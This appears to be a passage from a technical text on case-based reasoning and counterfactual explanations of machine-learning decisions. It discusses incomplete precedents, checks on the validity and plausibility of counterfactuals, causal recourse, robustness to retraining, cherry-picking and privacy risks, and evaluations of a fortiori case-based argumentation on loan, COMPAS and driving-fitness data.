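A police analyst who investigates a web shop has a related problem, because some of the facts are still unknown and finding them out takes time. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, show how precedents can tell the analyst which facts to look for. The Dutch police use a simplified version of their method. Their example has three precedents:

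| | Trustmark | Terms and conditions page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Trustworthy |
| Shop 2 | No | No | Yes | 5 | Fraudulent |
| Shop 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Fraudulent |
| New shop | No | Unknown | Unknown | 6 | ? |

A fake payment option is a safe payment method that the shop advertises but customers can't use. If the new shop has one, shop 3 forces the outcome "fraudulent", whether or not the new shop has a terms and conditions page. If it doesn't, no precedent settles the case. The analyst should therefore start a purchase to test the payment option and doesn't need to look for the page.

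Odekerken and colleagues call a case stable if it ends up in the same zone however its missing facts are filled in. If it is not stable, some of the missing facts are relevant. They prove that a missing fact is relevant exactly when, for some way of filling in the others, changing this one fact would move the case into a different zone. This is a counterfactual about a single feature whose true value nobody knows yet.

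Checking every way of filling the gaps would be slow, since six unknown features with six possible values each give 46,656 combinations. But if each feature has a single best and a single worst possible value, the program needs to check only the two extreme combinations. For example, if the precedents force "fraudulent" even for the combination most favourable to the shop, they force it for all the others. When some values have no ranking, there can be many extreme combinations, and no known method is fast in every case.

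The same shortcut can help with counterfactuals. Suppose a program treats the features a refused applicant can change as unknown, and limits each to the values she could reach. If the precedents don't force approval for the best combination of those values, no precedent can guarantee her a loan, and any advice must come from running the model.

To find the relevant facts, Odekerken and colleagues' program compares the incomplete case with each precedent and fills the gaps with the precedent's own values. If one of those values is impossible for the new case, the program uses the weakest possible value that is at least as strong. A counterfactual explainer needs this rule too. Suppose an approved applicant repaid over 30 months, but the bank now offers only 24 or 36. The explainer should use whichever of the two favours approval more than 30 months does.

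When the precedents leave a shop undecided, the analyst may choose either outcome, and adding that decision to the case base leaves fewer cases undecided. An explainer can add the model's answers in the same way. If the model rates a 35-year-old with two priors as low-risk, adding that case would force a low-risk rating for everyone aged 35 or over with at most two priors.

Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases*, also allow gaps in the precedents. They assume that the precedent's outcome holds for every possible value of the missing fact, so a precedent with a gap can force more outcomes. This is reasonable if a court would have reached the same decision regardless of the missing fact, but it is dangerous for training data, where a refusal with no recorded income would count as a refusal at every possible income. *Precedent-based reasoning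 with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support*, a later journal article by Odekerken and colleagues, adds a test of whether a user can decide an unstable case a certain way without making the case base inconsistent.

### When precedents conflict

Suppose the case base also contains the low-risk 35-year-old with five priors from the earlier example. The focus case, (35, 4), has no relevant differences from that precedent, so the list of required changes is empty. Read literally, an empty list means that the offender would have counted as low-risk if nothing had been different. A program should instead report that the prediction contradicts a precedent, which the offender can use to contest the prediction.

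Van Woerkom and his colleagues found that precedents force "will not reoffend" for 2,617 of the 3,014 people in the COMPAS data who did reoffend, or 87 per cent. If a model had correctly predicted that these people would reoffend, the method would have had no changes to suggest for them.

Conflicts also create a fourth zone, in which precedents force both outcomes. Here it covers people aged 35 to 40 with three to five priors, because (35, 5) forces low risk and (40, 3) forces high risk. If the model rates a 30-year-old with six priors as high-risk and the program changes his age and priors to match (35, 5), the altered case falls in this zone, where (40, 3) still forces high risk. The program therefore has to check that no precedent forces the original outcome for the altered case.

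A program that checks only the landmarks can now also miss a change free of conflict. With (35, 5) in the case base, (45, 4) is no longer a landmark, so the program would skip it. But if the 30-year-old were changed to match it, no high-risk precedent would apply to him.

A builder can relabel the precedents with the model's predictions or, as the police system does, keep conflicts out of the case base from the start. When an analyst's decision contradicts a precedent, the analyst can leave the new case out, delete the precedents that force the other outcome, or correct the facts of either those precedents or the new case. Odekerken and colleagues consider consistency a reasonable assumption here because the users control the case base.

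For legal databases, *When Precedents Clash* first excludes overruled precedents and, in some circumstances, decisions made in ignorance of a binding precedent. It then ranks the rest by court and date. A program could derive counterfactuals from the remaining precedents, but the required changes would depend on which court hears the case, because lower courts don't bind higher ones.

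## Checking that a counterfactual is valid

Keane and Smyth's method and one version of NICE gave the same answer for the refused applicant in the points example: with an income of £40,000 and debts of £4,000, she would have got the loan. The bank should check this answer before sending it, because a counterfactual that is true of the model can still describe an impossible person, and an applicant who acts on it can still be refused when she reapplies.

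### Does the prediction change?

The basic test is to run the altered case through the model that will make the next decision, using the exact values the applicant will see. In the example, the altered case scores 51 points, and the applicant needs 50. If the bank rounds debts to the nearest £5,000 in its letter, the case described there scores 49, and the bank has promised her a loan she would not qualify for. The bank should round each value in the safe direction (income up, debt down) and run the rounded case again.

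The applicant will also read "£40,000" as "£40,000 or more". That is correct for a points system, but a black-box model might approve her at £40,000 and refuse her at £45,000. A program can test some stronger values of each changed feature and, if the model refuses any of them, give her a range instead of a minimum.

### Could such a case exist?

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish between the plausible (believable) and the feasible (possible to do). Brughmans and colleagues give the example of an explanation in which loan applicants must wait until they are 140 years old.

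A program tests plausibility by comparing the altered case with the training data. It can measure the case's distance to the nearest real cases, or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. It can also compute the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the data around the altered case with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value means the case is isolated.

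These measures can disagree badly. When Brughmans and colleagues explained the decisions of random forests, DiCE ranked fourth of ten methods on one autoencoder-based measure but last by distance to the five nearest real cases. A builder should use at least two measures and look at the cases where they differ.

The choice of comparison cases also matters. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals with a local outlier factor near 1, but its definition compares each counterfactual with other generated ones, so a dense cluster of absurd applicants would pass. Comparing the counterfactual with real cases that had the desired outcome avoids this.

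Some impossible combinations look typical on every distance measure, so they need explicit rules. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) lets experts supply these rules, for example by setting the probability of pregnancy to zero for men. Both this method and FCx add penalties for broken rules to a score that the program tries to minimize. A counterfactual can still break a rule if doing so lowers the rest of the score by more than the penalty, so the builder should check the finished counterfactual against the rules again.

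### Is it connected to a real case?

A model can give the desired prediction in a region that contains no training examples of that outcome. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained a small random forest to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. It was 98 per cent accurate on new points, but inside the region it assigned to one group was a small pocket it assigned to the other, even though the pocket contained no training points from that other group. A search for the smallest change that alters the prediction can easily end in such a pocket.

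A counterfactual is called justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same predicted outcome, without crossing the decision boundary. A program can't check every point on a path, so it looks for a chain of points that all have the same prediction, each less than a small distance *ε* from the next. The program samples many points around the counterfactual, keeps those with the same prediction, and groups the ones that such chains connect. If the counterfactual's group contains a correctly classified training case, the counterfactual passes. Otherwise the program widens the search to reach more training cases. If *ε* is too large, a chain can jump across a region with a different prediction.

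Laugel and colleagues first measured how often unjustified counterfactuals exist near a case. They then ran three generation methods on the cases where at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data and model | Cases with any unjustified counterfactual nearby | Generated counterfactuals that were justified, high-risk cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
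| Crescents, random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93–100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

The first column of percentages overstates the problem in practice, since one bad point among many is enough to count. On the housing and reoffending data, at most 16 per cent of the generated counterfactuals were unjustified, even for high-risk cases. The 63 per cent for Iris is probably based on very few flowers, because the average risk in that data set was low.

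A correctly classified nearest unlike neighbour is automatically justified. For an altered case, a quick test is to move in small steps along the straight line towards that neighbour, checking the prediction at each step. If the prediction never changes, the counterfactual is justified. If it does change, a longer path with no change may still exist, so the program should run the full test or copy more of the neighbour's values.

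Some models need no test because all their counterfactuals are justified. Laugel and colleagues note this for logistic regression, and it also holds for any model that respects the feature directions, as long as all features are numerical. Let *E* be the altered case and *A* any correctly classified real case with the same predicted outcome. We can strengthen *E* for that outcome until it is at least as strong as *A* on every feature, then weaken it until it equals *A*. Every point on the way up is at least as strong as *E*, and every point on the way down is at least as strong as *A*, so the prediction never changes. However, *A* can be very far from *E*. A linear model that favours older applicants would approve the 140-year-old, and this counterfactual would count as justified, so the plausibility check is still necessary.

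### Can the person make the change?

The refused applicant can't undo her two missed payments. A builder should mark each feature as fixed, able to move in only one direction, or free to change, and reject any advice that breaks these limits. Markou and colleagues require that age never falls and that anyone who gains education also gets older. They set no minimum increase in age, so a doctorate completed in a year would pass. Asking applicants what they could change, and by when, would give better limits.

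Even when a feature can change, a counterfactual may not specify how to change it. "Earn £8,000 more" might mean overtime, a promotion or a second job, which differ in difficulty and side effects. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn about this gap between a model's features and real-world actions. They add that translating features into actions takes subjective choices and that explanations of this kind give the decision-maker unchecked power.

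Locking features can also hide grounds for contesting a decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes someone who can't enter an event because a model links her country of origin to a high risk of Covid. She can't change where she comes from, but she needs to know about the link to contest the decision. An explainer should therefore search for counterfactuals twice, once with the features a person can't change locked, to find advice, and once with them free to vary, to find grounds for complaint.

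### Does one change alter other features?

Suppose the applicant pays her debts down to £4,000 and moves to a job that pays £40,000. Her time in her current job falls from two years to zero, which lowers her score by four points. She now has 47 points, and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was true, but it described someone with a higher income, lower debts and everything else unchanged. With a new job, she would have needed a salary of £43,000.

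The causal objection to treating counterfactuals as advice is that changing one feature can change others. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the listed features generally guarantees the described case if, and only if, those features affect no others. In their example, farmers learn that a higher rice paddy would improve their yield. But the temperature might fall by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, and the model might then predict the same poor yield as before.

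Ignoring side effects can also make advice too demanding. In another of their examples, a bank approves a loan if the customer's salary plus five times her savings is at least $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. If only one of these changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if she saves 30 per cent of her salary, a raise also increases her savings, and a salary of $85,000 is enough.

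The calculation uses a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature. The equation combines the feature's causes with a background factor that stands for everything unrecorded. Here savings = 0.3 × salary + *U*, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factor from the facts: *U* = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the feature that the person will change: salary = 85,000.
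3. Recalculate the features it affects: savings = 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The program then runs the result through the bank's model: 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Builders rarely have such equations. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that no program can guarantee successful advice without the full causal model. If the builder knows only which features affect which others, a program can still find advice that works with high probability.

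The two methods from 2026 try to learn the links between features from data, and both need caution. Markou and colleagues use a standard algorithm to infer a causal graph from statistical tests, then penalize counterfactuals in which unlinked features vary together. But if education raises salaries and salaries raise savings, education and savings should vary together even without a direct link. Bobek and colleagues present their learned dependencies only as limits on what is plausible, not as true causal models. That claim is easier to defend, but it means that a counterfactual consistent with the dependencies may still fail as advice.

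### Intervening or reasoning back

"If you had saved $30,000" can mean that someone gives the customer $5,000 while her salary stays at $75,000. This is an intervention, which overrides the equation for savings and leaves the background factors unchanged. The phrase can also mean that the equations still hold but her starting situation was different. She might have earned about $91,700 and saved at the usual rate, or been thriftier on the same salary. This second reading is called backtracking, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops a version of it for structural causal models.

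De Aguas and Jullum (2026) argue in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that interventions suit the question "what can I do?" and backtracking suits "what would have had to be different?" They consider unrestricted backtracking too permissive because it lets any background factor change, including irrelevant ones. In their version, the builder chooses which factors may vary. For example, if only the factor behind the customer's savings can vary, the explanation can't involve a higher salary. If the builder lets too few factors vary, the desired case may become impossible.

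The builder also has to decide how plausible each alternative background is for this particular person. De Aguas and Jullum point out that this generally can't be determined from data, so a builder should check whether the explanation changes under other reasonable assumptions.

A real precedent fits the backtracking reading because an approved applicant's salary and savings arose together, so they are consistent with each other. But the precedent doesn't show what would happen to the refused applicant's savings if she changed her salary.

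### Will the change improve the real outcome?

A bank's model predicts whether an applicant will repay. If she pays off £5,000 of debt, her score rises and she is better able to repay. If she moves the debt to a relative who doesn't report it, her score rises just as much, but she still owes the money. König and colleagues make the same distinction for a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. Cough drops can hide a visitor's symptoms and change the prediction without curing an infection, whereas vaccination lowers the actual risk.

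Their method looks for the cheapest action *a* that makes the good outcome *Y* = 1 likely enough:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | do(*a*), *x*) ≥ *γ*,

where *x* is the person's present situation, do(*a*) means carrying out the action, and *γ* is a required probability. This restricts the advice to causes of the real outcome. If the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement, the chance of acceptance is at least (*γ* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the score needed for approval. With *γ* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, that is 90 per cent.

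König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals with this method on simulated people, whose real outcomes they could calculate. They also tested whether other models trained on the same data would accept the changed cases. The table shows results for the version of their method tailored to individuals, with *γ* = 0.95.

| Simulation | Type of advice | Outcome improved | Model accepts | Retrained models accept | Cost |
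|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| | Improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| | Improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |
| Three features, one an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.3 |
| | Improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| Three features, all causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.1 |
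| | Improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |

In the programming simulation, the counterfactual advice was only to polish a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The improvement method's advice was to get a degree or more experience, which took over eight times as much effort. In the Covid simulation, every retrained model still gave a favourable prediction after people followed the counterfactual advice, although nobody's health improved. Advice can therefore remain valid after retraining without improving the real outcome. Even when every feature was a cause of the outcome, only 41 per cent of people improved, since a counterfactual stops at the decision boundary, where the chance of a good outcome is about even.

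König and colleagues obtained these results after giving their method correct causal knowledge, which few lenders have. A builder without it can at least ask an expert whether each changed feature influences the real outcome or only indicates it.

### Will the advice still work later?

Following the advice would leave the applicant one point above the threshold. If she pays her debts down to £4,600 instead of £4,000, she gets 49.8 points and the bank refuses her. A program can test for this by varying each value by as much as it might realistically miss its target. Advice that aims further inside the approval region fixes this but is harder to follow.

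The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she reapplies. Brughmans and colleagues tested such a change by checking whether counterfactuals for one model kept the desired outcome under another type of model trained on the same data. The table gives fuller results from this test, showing the share of counterfactuals that did.

| Method | Neural network, then random forest | Random forest, then neural network |
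|---|---|---|
| Unaltered neighbour, correctly classified | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| Unaltered neighbour, What-If Tool | 85.6% | 78.7% |
| NICE, plausibility | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| NICE, sparsity | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| DiCE | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 43.4% | 40.4% |

The What-If Tool also uses neighbours that the model misclassifies, which probably explains part of its lower score. Switching to another type of model is a harsher test than routine retraining, but a failure rate of more than half is too high for advice that might take someone years to follow. A builder can train several versions of the model and keep only the counterfactuals that are valid for all of them.

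The bank could instead promise to honour its advice. König and colleagues think that advice should either remain valid indefinitely or carry a clear expiry date. They also point out that if the advice doesn't improve the real outcome, the promise commits the bank to decisions it knows are wrong.

Counterfactual advice can become invalid because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours applicants with more GitHub activity. If many rejected applicants use tools that generate activity automatically, GitHub activity stops indicating skill, and the retrained model ignores it. In a simulation based on real college admissions data, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80 per cent after retraining. When the advice was to change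 only causes of the outcome, the acceptance rate held up in every setting tested. The simulation was deliberately designed to make effects easier to change than causes, so the 80 per cent fall shows how severe the problem can be, not how common it is.

Changing only causes doesn't guarantee success either. In an example from König and colleagues, 55 per cent of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts everyone with a degree. The rejected applicants have no degree and tend to be less able to work independently, which the model can't observe directly. If they all get degrees, only about 18 per cent of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including applicants the old model would have accepted. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen if neither the model nor the advice relies on effects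 of the real outcome, but such a model may be much less accurate.

### Why valid answers differ

NICE gave the applicant one answer with its sparsity reward and a different one with its proximity reward. Both are true, because a counterfactual gives one set of changes that would have been enough to change the decision and doesn't rule out others. Methods differ in how they measure distance, which values they try and which qualities they favour. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying answers that ten algorithms gave for one applicant in an Australian credit data set.

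The variety helps an engineer look for faults in a model, and Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several diverse counterfactuals because the smallest change isn't always the most helpful. But the bank chooses which one the applicant sees. If its model penalizes people born abroad, the bank can hide this by picking a method whose answer mentions only income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this kind of selection. A bank can make cherry-picking harder by fixing its method, distance measure and locked features before it sees any applications, and by recording every counterfactual the program finds. An auditor can then run the same search and compare the results.

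### Real cases, invented cases and privacy

An unaltered, correctly classified neighbour is a real case, is justified and tends to remain valid when the model changes, but the applicant may not be able to match it. Its label may also be wrong. Requiring the model's prediction to match the label excludes some mislabelled cases, but a flexible model can learn wrong labels, so someone should check the cases that serve as the neighbour for many applicants.

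The neighbour is also a person with a right to privacy. Brughmans and colleagues write that counterfactuals let companies explain decisions without disclosing private data, but the unaltered version of their method reveals a complete record. A reader who recognizes a former applicant from her job, age and postcode would also learn her income and debts. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites research on such linkage attacks, and on attacks that use explanations to find out whether someone's record was in the training data. Mixed cases reveal less, but they can still disclose exact values, such as applicant P's income of £40,000 and debt of £4,000. Invented cases can instead leak information about the model. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactuals can help people copy a proprietary model or game it.

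A builder can leave out features the explanation doesn't need and show only combinations of values that many past applicants share. Rounding helps too, but the program has to run the rounded counterfactual through the model again.

An a fortiori argument needs only limits, not exact values. In the original loan example, the applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and wants £20,000. The bank can cite case B by telling her that it refused someone who earned more than £35,000, owed less than £7,000 and asked for less than £19,000. The precedent still forces her refusal, and she learns less about the person in case B than she would from the exact figures.

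## Whether precedents explain the model or only justify its output

The bank can cite case B accurately and protect the privacy of the person in it without knowing whether B had anything to do with the refusal. Suppose the bank has two models. One weighs income, debt and the amount requested, and the other refuses everyone from certain postcodes. Both refuse the applicant, and the case base doesn't record postcodes. A fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA) takes only the predicted outcome from the model, so it cites the same precedent for both. If the second model made the decision, the applicant is correctly told that the bank refused someone with a better application, but not that the model refused her because of her postcode.

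### The objection and the reply

Even if the model also refuses B and respects the feature directions, B shows only that the refusal is consistent with the model's other outputs, not what produced it. B may also have had little influence on the model during training. The bank could test this by deleting B, retraining the model and resubmitting the application. With thousands of other rows in the training data, the new model would usually refuse the applicant again.

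In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma accept that their explanations may differ completely from how the model works. They aim only to show which assumptions would justify the prediction, so that the user can reject those assumptions.

Prakken and Ratsma also respond to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She says an explanation system that predicted as well as the black box would make the black box unnecessary, while one that predicted worse might lead people to reject correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma answer that their method makes no predictions of its own, so it can't compete with the model.

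This resolves Rudin's worry about rival predictions but leaves the opposite danger, that a method able to justify any output may lead people to accept wrong ones.

### A wrong prediction with a good precedent

In the COMPAS data, the case of the 49-year-old woman with no prior offences forces "will reoffend" for 2,296 people who did not reoffend. If a model wrongly predicts that one of these people will reoffend, the proponent can cite the woman's case. The focus case has no relevant differences from hers, so the explanation contains no compensation claims for the user to reject. Prakken and Ratsma's reply therefore fails when a wrong prediction has a precedent that fits perfectly, although it works when a precedent needs defending.

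Such errors are common. Prakken and Ratsma reversed the outcome of every case in their data and checked how often a precedent still forced it. They found much lower percentages than for the true outcomes, as one would hope. But a classifier's real mistakes had far more support than these reversed outcomes:

| Share with a forcing precedent | Churn, 500 cases | Churn, full data | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
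| True outcome, reversed | 15.8% | 51.6% | 20.2% |
| Classifier's actual errors | 59.3% | 93.5% | 68.8% |

This is probably because the classifier learned from the same cases that serve as precedents. It tends to err where those cases favor the wrong outcome, so the precedents tend to support its mistakes.

A better warning sign is that the precedents also force the opposite outcome. On the full Churn data, the classifier's F1 score was 0.89 for consistent cases and 0.72 for inconsistent ones. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the classifier finds.

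### Retrieving cases with the model's own weights

Letting the model determine which cases count as similar can bring the explanation closer to the model. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) pairs a neural network with a case-based program, its "twin", which searches the same training data. In the paper's best method, the twin compares cases by how much each feature contributed to the network's output, rather than by the feature values themselves.

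In a model that adds up weighted features, the contribution of feature *i* is its value times its weight:

*cᵢ* = *wᵢ* × *xᵢ*.

Under the bank's points system, the applicant with two missed payments scored 33 points and faced a refusal. When each difference is divided by the feature's range, her nearest neighbour is P, whom the bank approved, at a distance of 1.11. R, whom the bank refused, is at 1.41, mostly because R owns a home and she rents. But owning a home is worth only five points. Measured in points, R differs from her by 17, Q by 19 and P by 36, so the twin would pick R, whose outcome matches the model's prediction.

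However, R earned less and owed more than the applicant, so she can argue that R deserved a refusal and she does not. Contributions identify cases that the model treats alike, but those cases do not necessarily force the outcome. To find precedents that meet both conditions, a builder can discard every precedent with a relevant difference and rank the rest by contribution.

A neural network has no single fixed weight for each feature, so Kenny and Keane estimate each feature's contribution by tracing the output back through the network's layers and dividing it among the inputs. This requires access to the network's internals, which AF-CBA does not need.

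They measured how often the twin and the network made the same prediction. On seven tabular data sets, an ordinary nearest-neighbour search agreed with the network on 91.1 per cent of predictions on average. Nugent and Cunningham's local linear model raised this to 93.3 per cent, and the best contribution method, which used DeepLIFT, reached 99.0 per cent. In five tests on images, agreement rose from 84.9 to 99.6 per cent.

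These figures make the method look better than it is, for two reasons. Kenny and Keane first removed every training case that the network misclassified. They report that agreement was lower with those cases left in, though the ranking of the methods barely changed. Also, when there are more than two classes, the program calculates the focus case's contributions to the class that the network has already predicted, so the twin's input contains information about the answer it is supposed to match. This may partly explain why agreement was perfect on all three tabular data sets with more than two classes, but between 96.7 and 99.1 per cent on the four with two. Kenny and Keane suggest instead that the extra weights in the network's final layer help to separate the classes.

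The retrieved cases can still make a mistake understandable. When a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, the twin found three zeros that looked like sixes. For a correctly read 4, the most important feature was the gap at the top, and the nearest unlike neighbour was a 9, which has a stroke closing that gap. Many other methods compare images by how strongly they activate the network's neurons. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), weighting those activations by their connections to the predicted class finds neighbours in which similar features mattered for the prediction.

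A twin is more faithful to the model than a search that ignores it, but the network never looks up past cases. Kenny and Keane themselves say the method is much closer to justifying an output than to revealing how the system reached it.

A twin can also predict better than the model it explains. In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues built a case-based twin for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and used XGBoost's feature importances as the twin's weights. The twin on its own gave the most accurate local predictions. When this happens, Rudin's argument applies and the black box is unnecessary.

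### Letting the precedents decide

If a model uses the precedents to make its prediction, the cited case is part of the computation and the objection largely no longer applies. Peters and colleagues tested AF-CBA as a predictor in 2026. Their program checked whether each outcome could be defended without empty compensation. If only one could, the program predicted that outcome. Otherwise, it predicted the more common outcome in the data.

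Peters and colleagues used 500 master's applicants from the Admission dataset and 7,000 cases each from Churn, COMPAS and a database of terrorist attacks, where the task was to identify suicide attacks. They compared AF-CBA with a decision tree and a random forest, both with default settings. AF-CBA's compensation rules came from either the rule-based preferences described earlier, which they call conditional, or the simpler global ones.

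Accuracy is a poor measure here because one outcome is often much more common. Only 5.2 per cent of the attacks were suicide attacks, so a program that always answers "no" is 94.8 per cent accurate. Peters and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* and *TN* are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong ones. An MCC of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 means the predictions are no better than chance, and −1 means every prediction is wrong. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention.

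The table gives the average MCC from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The figures in brackets come from a separate 20 per cent of the data that Peters and colleagues held back.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA, conditional | AF-CBA, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.28 (0.59) | 0.27 (0.55) | 0.46 (0.43) | 0.51 (0.46) |
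| Churn | 0.31 (0.28) | 0.44 (0.41) | 0.36 (0.33) | 0.27 (0.24) |
| Suicide attacks | 0.80 (0.82) | 0.82 (0.81) | 0.38 (0.11) | 0.20 (0.18) |
| COMPAS | 0.18 (0.11) | 0.22 (0.14) | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.04) |

AF-CBA seems to perform best on Admission, but the ranking reverses on the held-back data, which contain only about eight refused applicants. On Churn, conditional AF-CBA performed better than the decision tree but worse than the random forest. On the suicide attacks it performed far worse than both, although the accuracies look close, at 95 per cent for AF-CBA and 98 for the other two.

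The fallback made many of these predictions. With conditional preferences, the program could defend the following outcomes:

| | One outcome | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Churn | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Suicide attacks | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| COMPAS | 14% | 86% | 0% |

With global preferences, the share of cases with exactly one defensible outcome fell to 75 per cent on the Admission and suicide attack datasets, 19 per cent on Churn and 3 per cent on COMPAS. In nearly all the other cases, both outcomes were defensible.

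Peters and colleagues then recalculated the scores for the cases with one defensible outcome, where the precedents alone had made the prediction. With conditional preferences, the results were:

| | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0.30 (0.64) | 0.32 (0.64) | 0.53 (0.52) |
| Churn | 0.36 (0.35) | 0.48 (0.49) | 0.50 (0.49) |
| Suicide attacks | 0.75 (0.44) | 0.80 (0.51) | 0.65 (0.47) |
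| COMPAS | 0.25 (0.24) | 0.36 (0.38) | 0.43 (0.40) |

On COMPAS, AF-CBA had an MCC of 0.43 in cross-validation, compared with 0.36 for the random forest and 0.25 for the decision tree. The cases in this comparison were also easier for the other models, since the random forest had scored only 0.22 on the full data. On the held-back data, AF-CBA's lead over the random forest shrank to 0.02, and both were 73 per cent accurate.

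The comparison also favours AF-CBA, because the program selected the cases on which it was most confident. The number of trees that agree is a measure of a random forest's confidence, so a fairer test would score the forest on the same number of its own most confident predictions.

### How large the explanations are

AF-CBA explains the decision in each case with a separate tree of arguments. No branch was longer than three moves: a citation, an attack and a reply. A single decision tree covers all cases, but the explanation of one prediction is only the path from the root to a leaf.

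| | Decision tree: average path | Decision tree: leaves | AF-CBA: average branches | AF-CBA: most branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 4.9 | 38 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Churn | 11.1 | 1,091 | 2.4 | 121 |
| Suicide attacks | 6.6 | 118 | 1.9 | 56 |
| COMPAS | 14.6 | 1,993 | 71.9 | 1,093 |

These AF-CBA figures are for conditional preferences. Peters and colleagues compare the number of branches in AF-CBA's arguments with the number of leaves in the decision trees, and conclude that AF-CBA's explanations are simpler on every data set. But a person who wants to understand one prediction needs to read only one path through the tree. On COMPAS, that path has about 15 conditions, while the AF-CBA argument has about 72 branches. On the other three data sets AF-CBA's explanations are short, although one move may compare two cases on many features. A builder could also shorten the decision trees by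 limiting their depth, which the default settings do not limit.

Letting the precedents decide also leaves a black box in place, because the program learns its compensation rules from a separate model made of many decision trees. A user can see and reject the claim that one feature outweighs another, but how the model arrived at that claim is as hard to inspect as before.

### Deciding who is fit to drive

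The Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification decides whether applicants are healthy enough to drive. Clear rules settle many applications, and medical experts decide the rest. Government policy makes the office reluctant to use machine learning, because it is hard to explain. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) tested whether past decisions could support the experts instead.

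After removing obvious errors, Nouwens and colleagues had 30,584 cases. They derived feature directions from correlations, and an expert from the office corrected the directions. The experts usually leave a field blank if there is no problem, so the researchers replaced blanks with the value that most favours a decision of "fit". But 14,741 cases contained free text, which has no natural order, so the a fortiori test couldn't use those cases.

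They also built a similarity measure that ignores directions. Two equal values, or two blanks, differ by 0, and a blank and a filled field differ by 1. Two different texts differ by 0.75 rather than 1 because both record a problem. For two positive numbers, the measure divides their difference by their sum, so eyesight scores of 0.5 and 1.0 differ by 0.33.

They used 80 per cent of the cases as precedents and tested four ways of deciding 7,630 others. In the table, precision is the share of "fit" predictions that matched the expert's decision, and recall is the share of fit applicants that the method identified.

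| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar case only | 90.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise most similar case | 90.5% | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "fit" | 62.2% | 96.5% | 69.6% |
| Forced outcome, otherwise "unfit" | 95.2% | 27.6% | 63.9% |

The paper's abstract describes the combined method as the most accurate, but using only the most similar case was slightly more accurate. Nouwens's master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), also reports that the combination did not outperform similarity alone.

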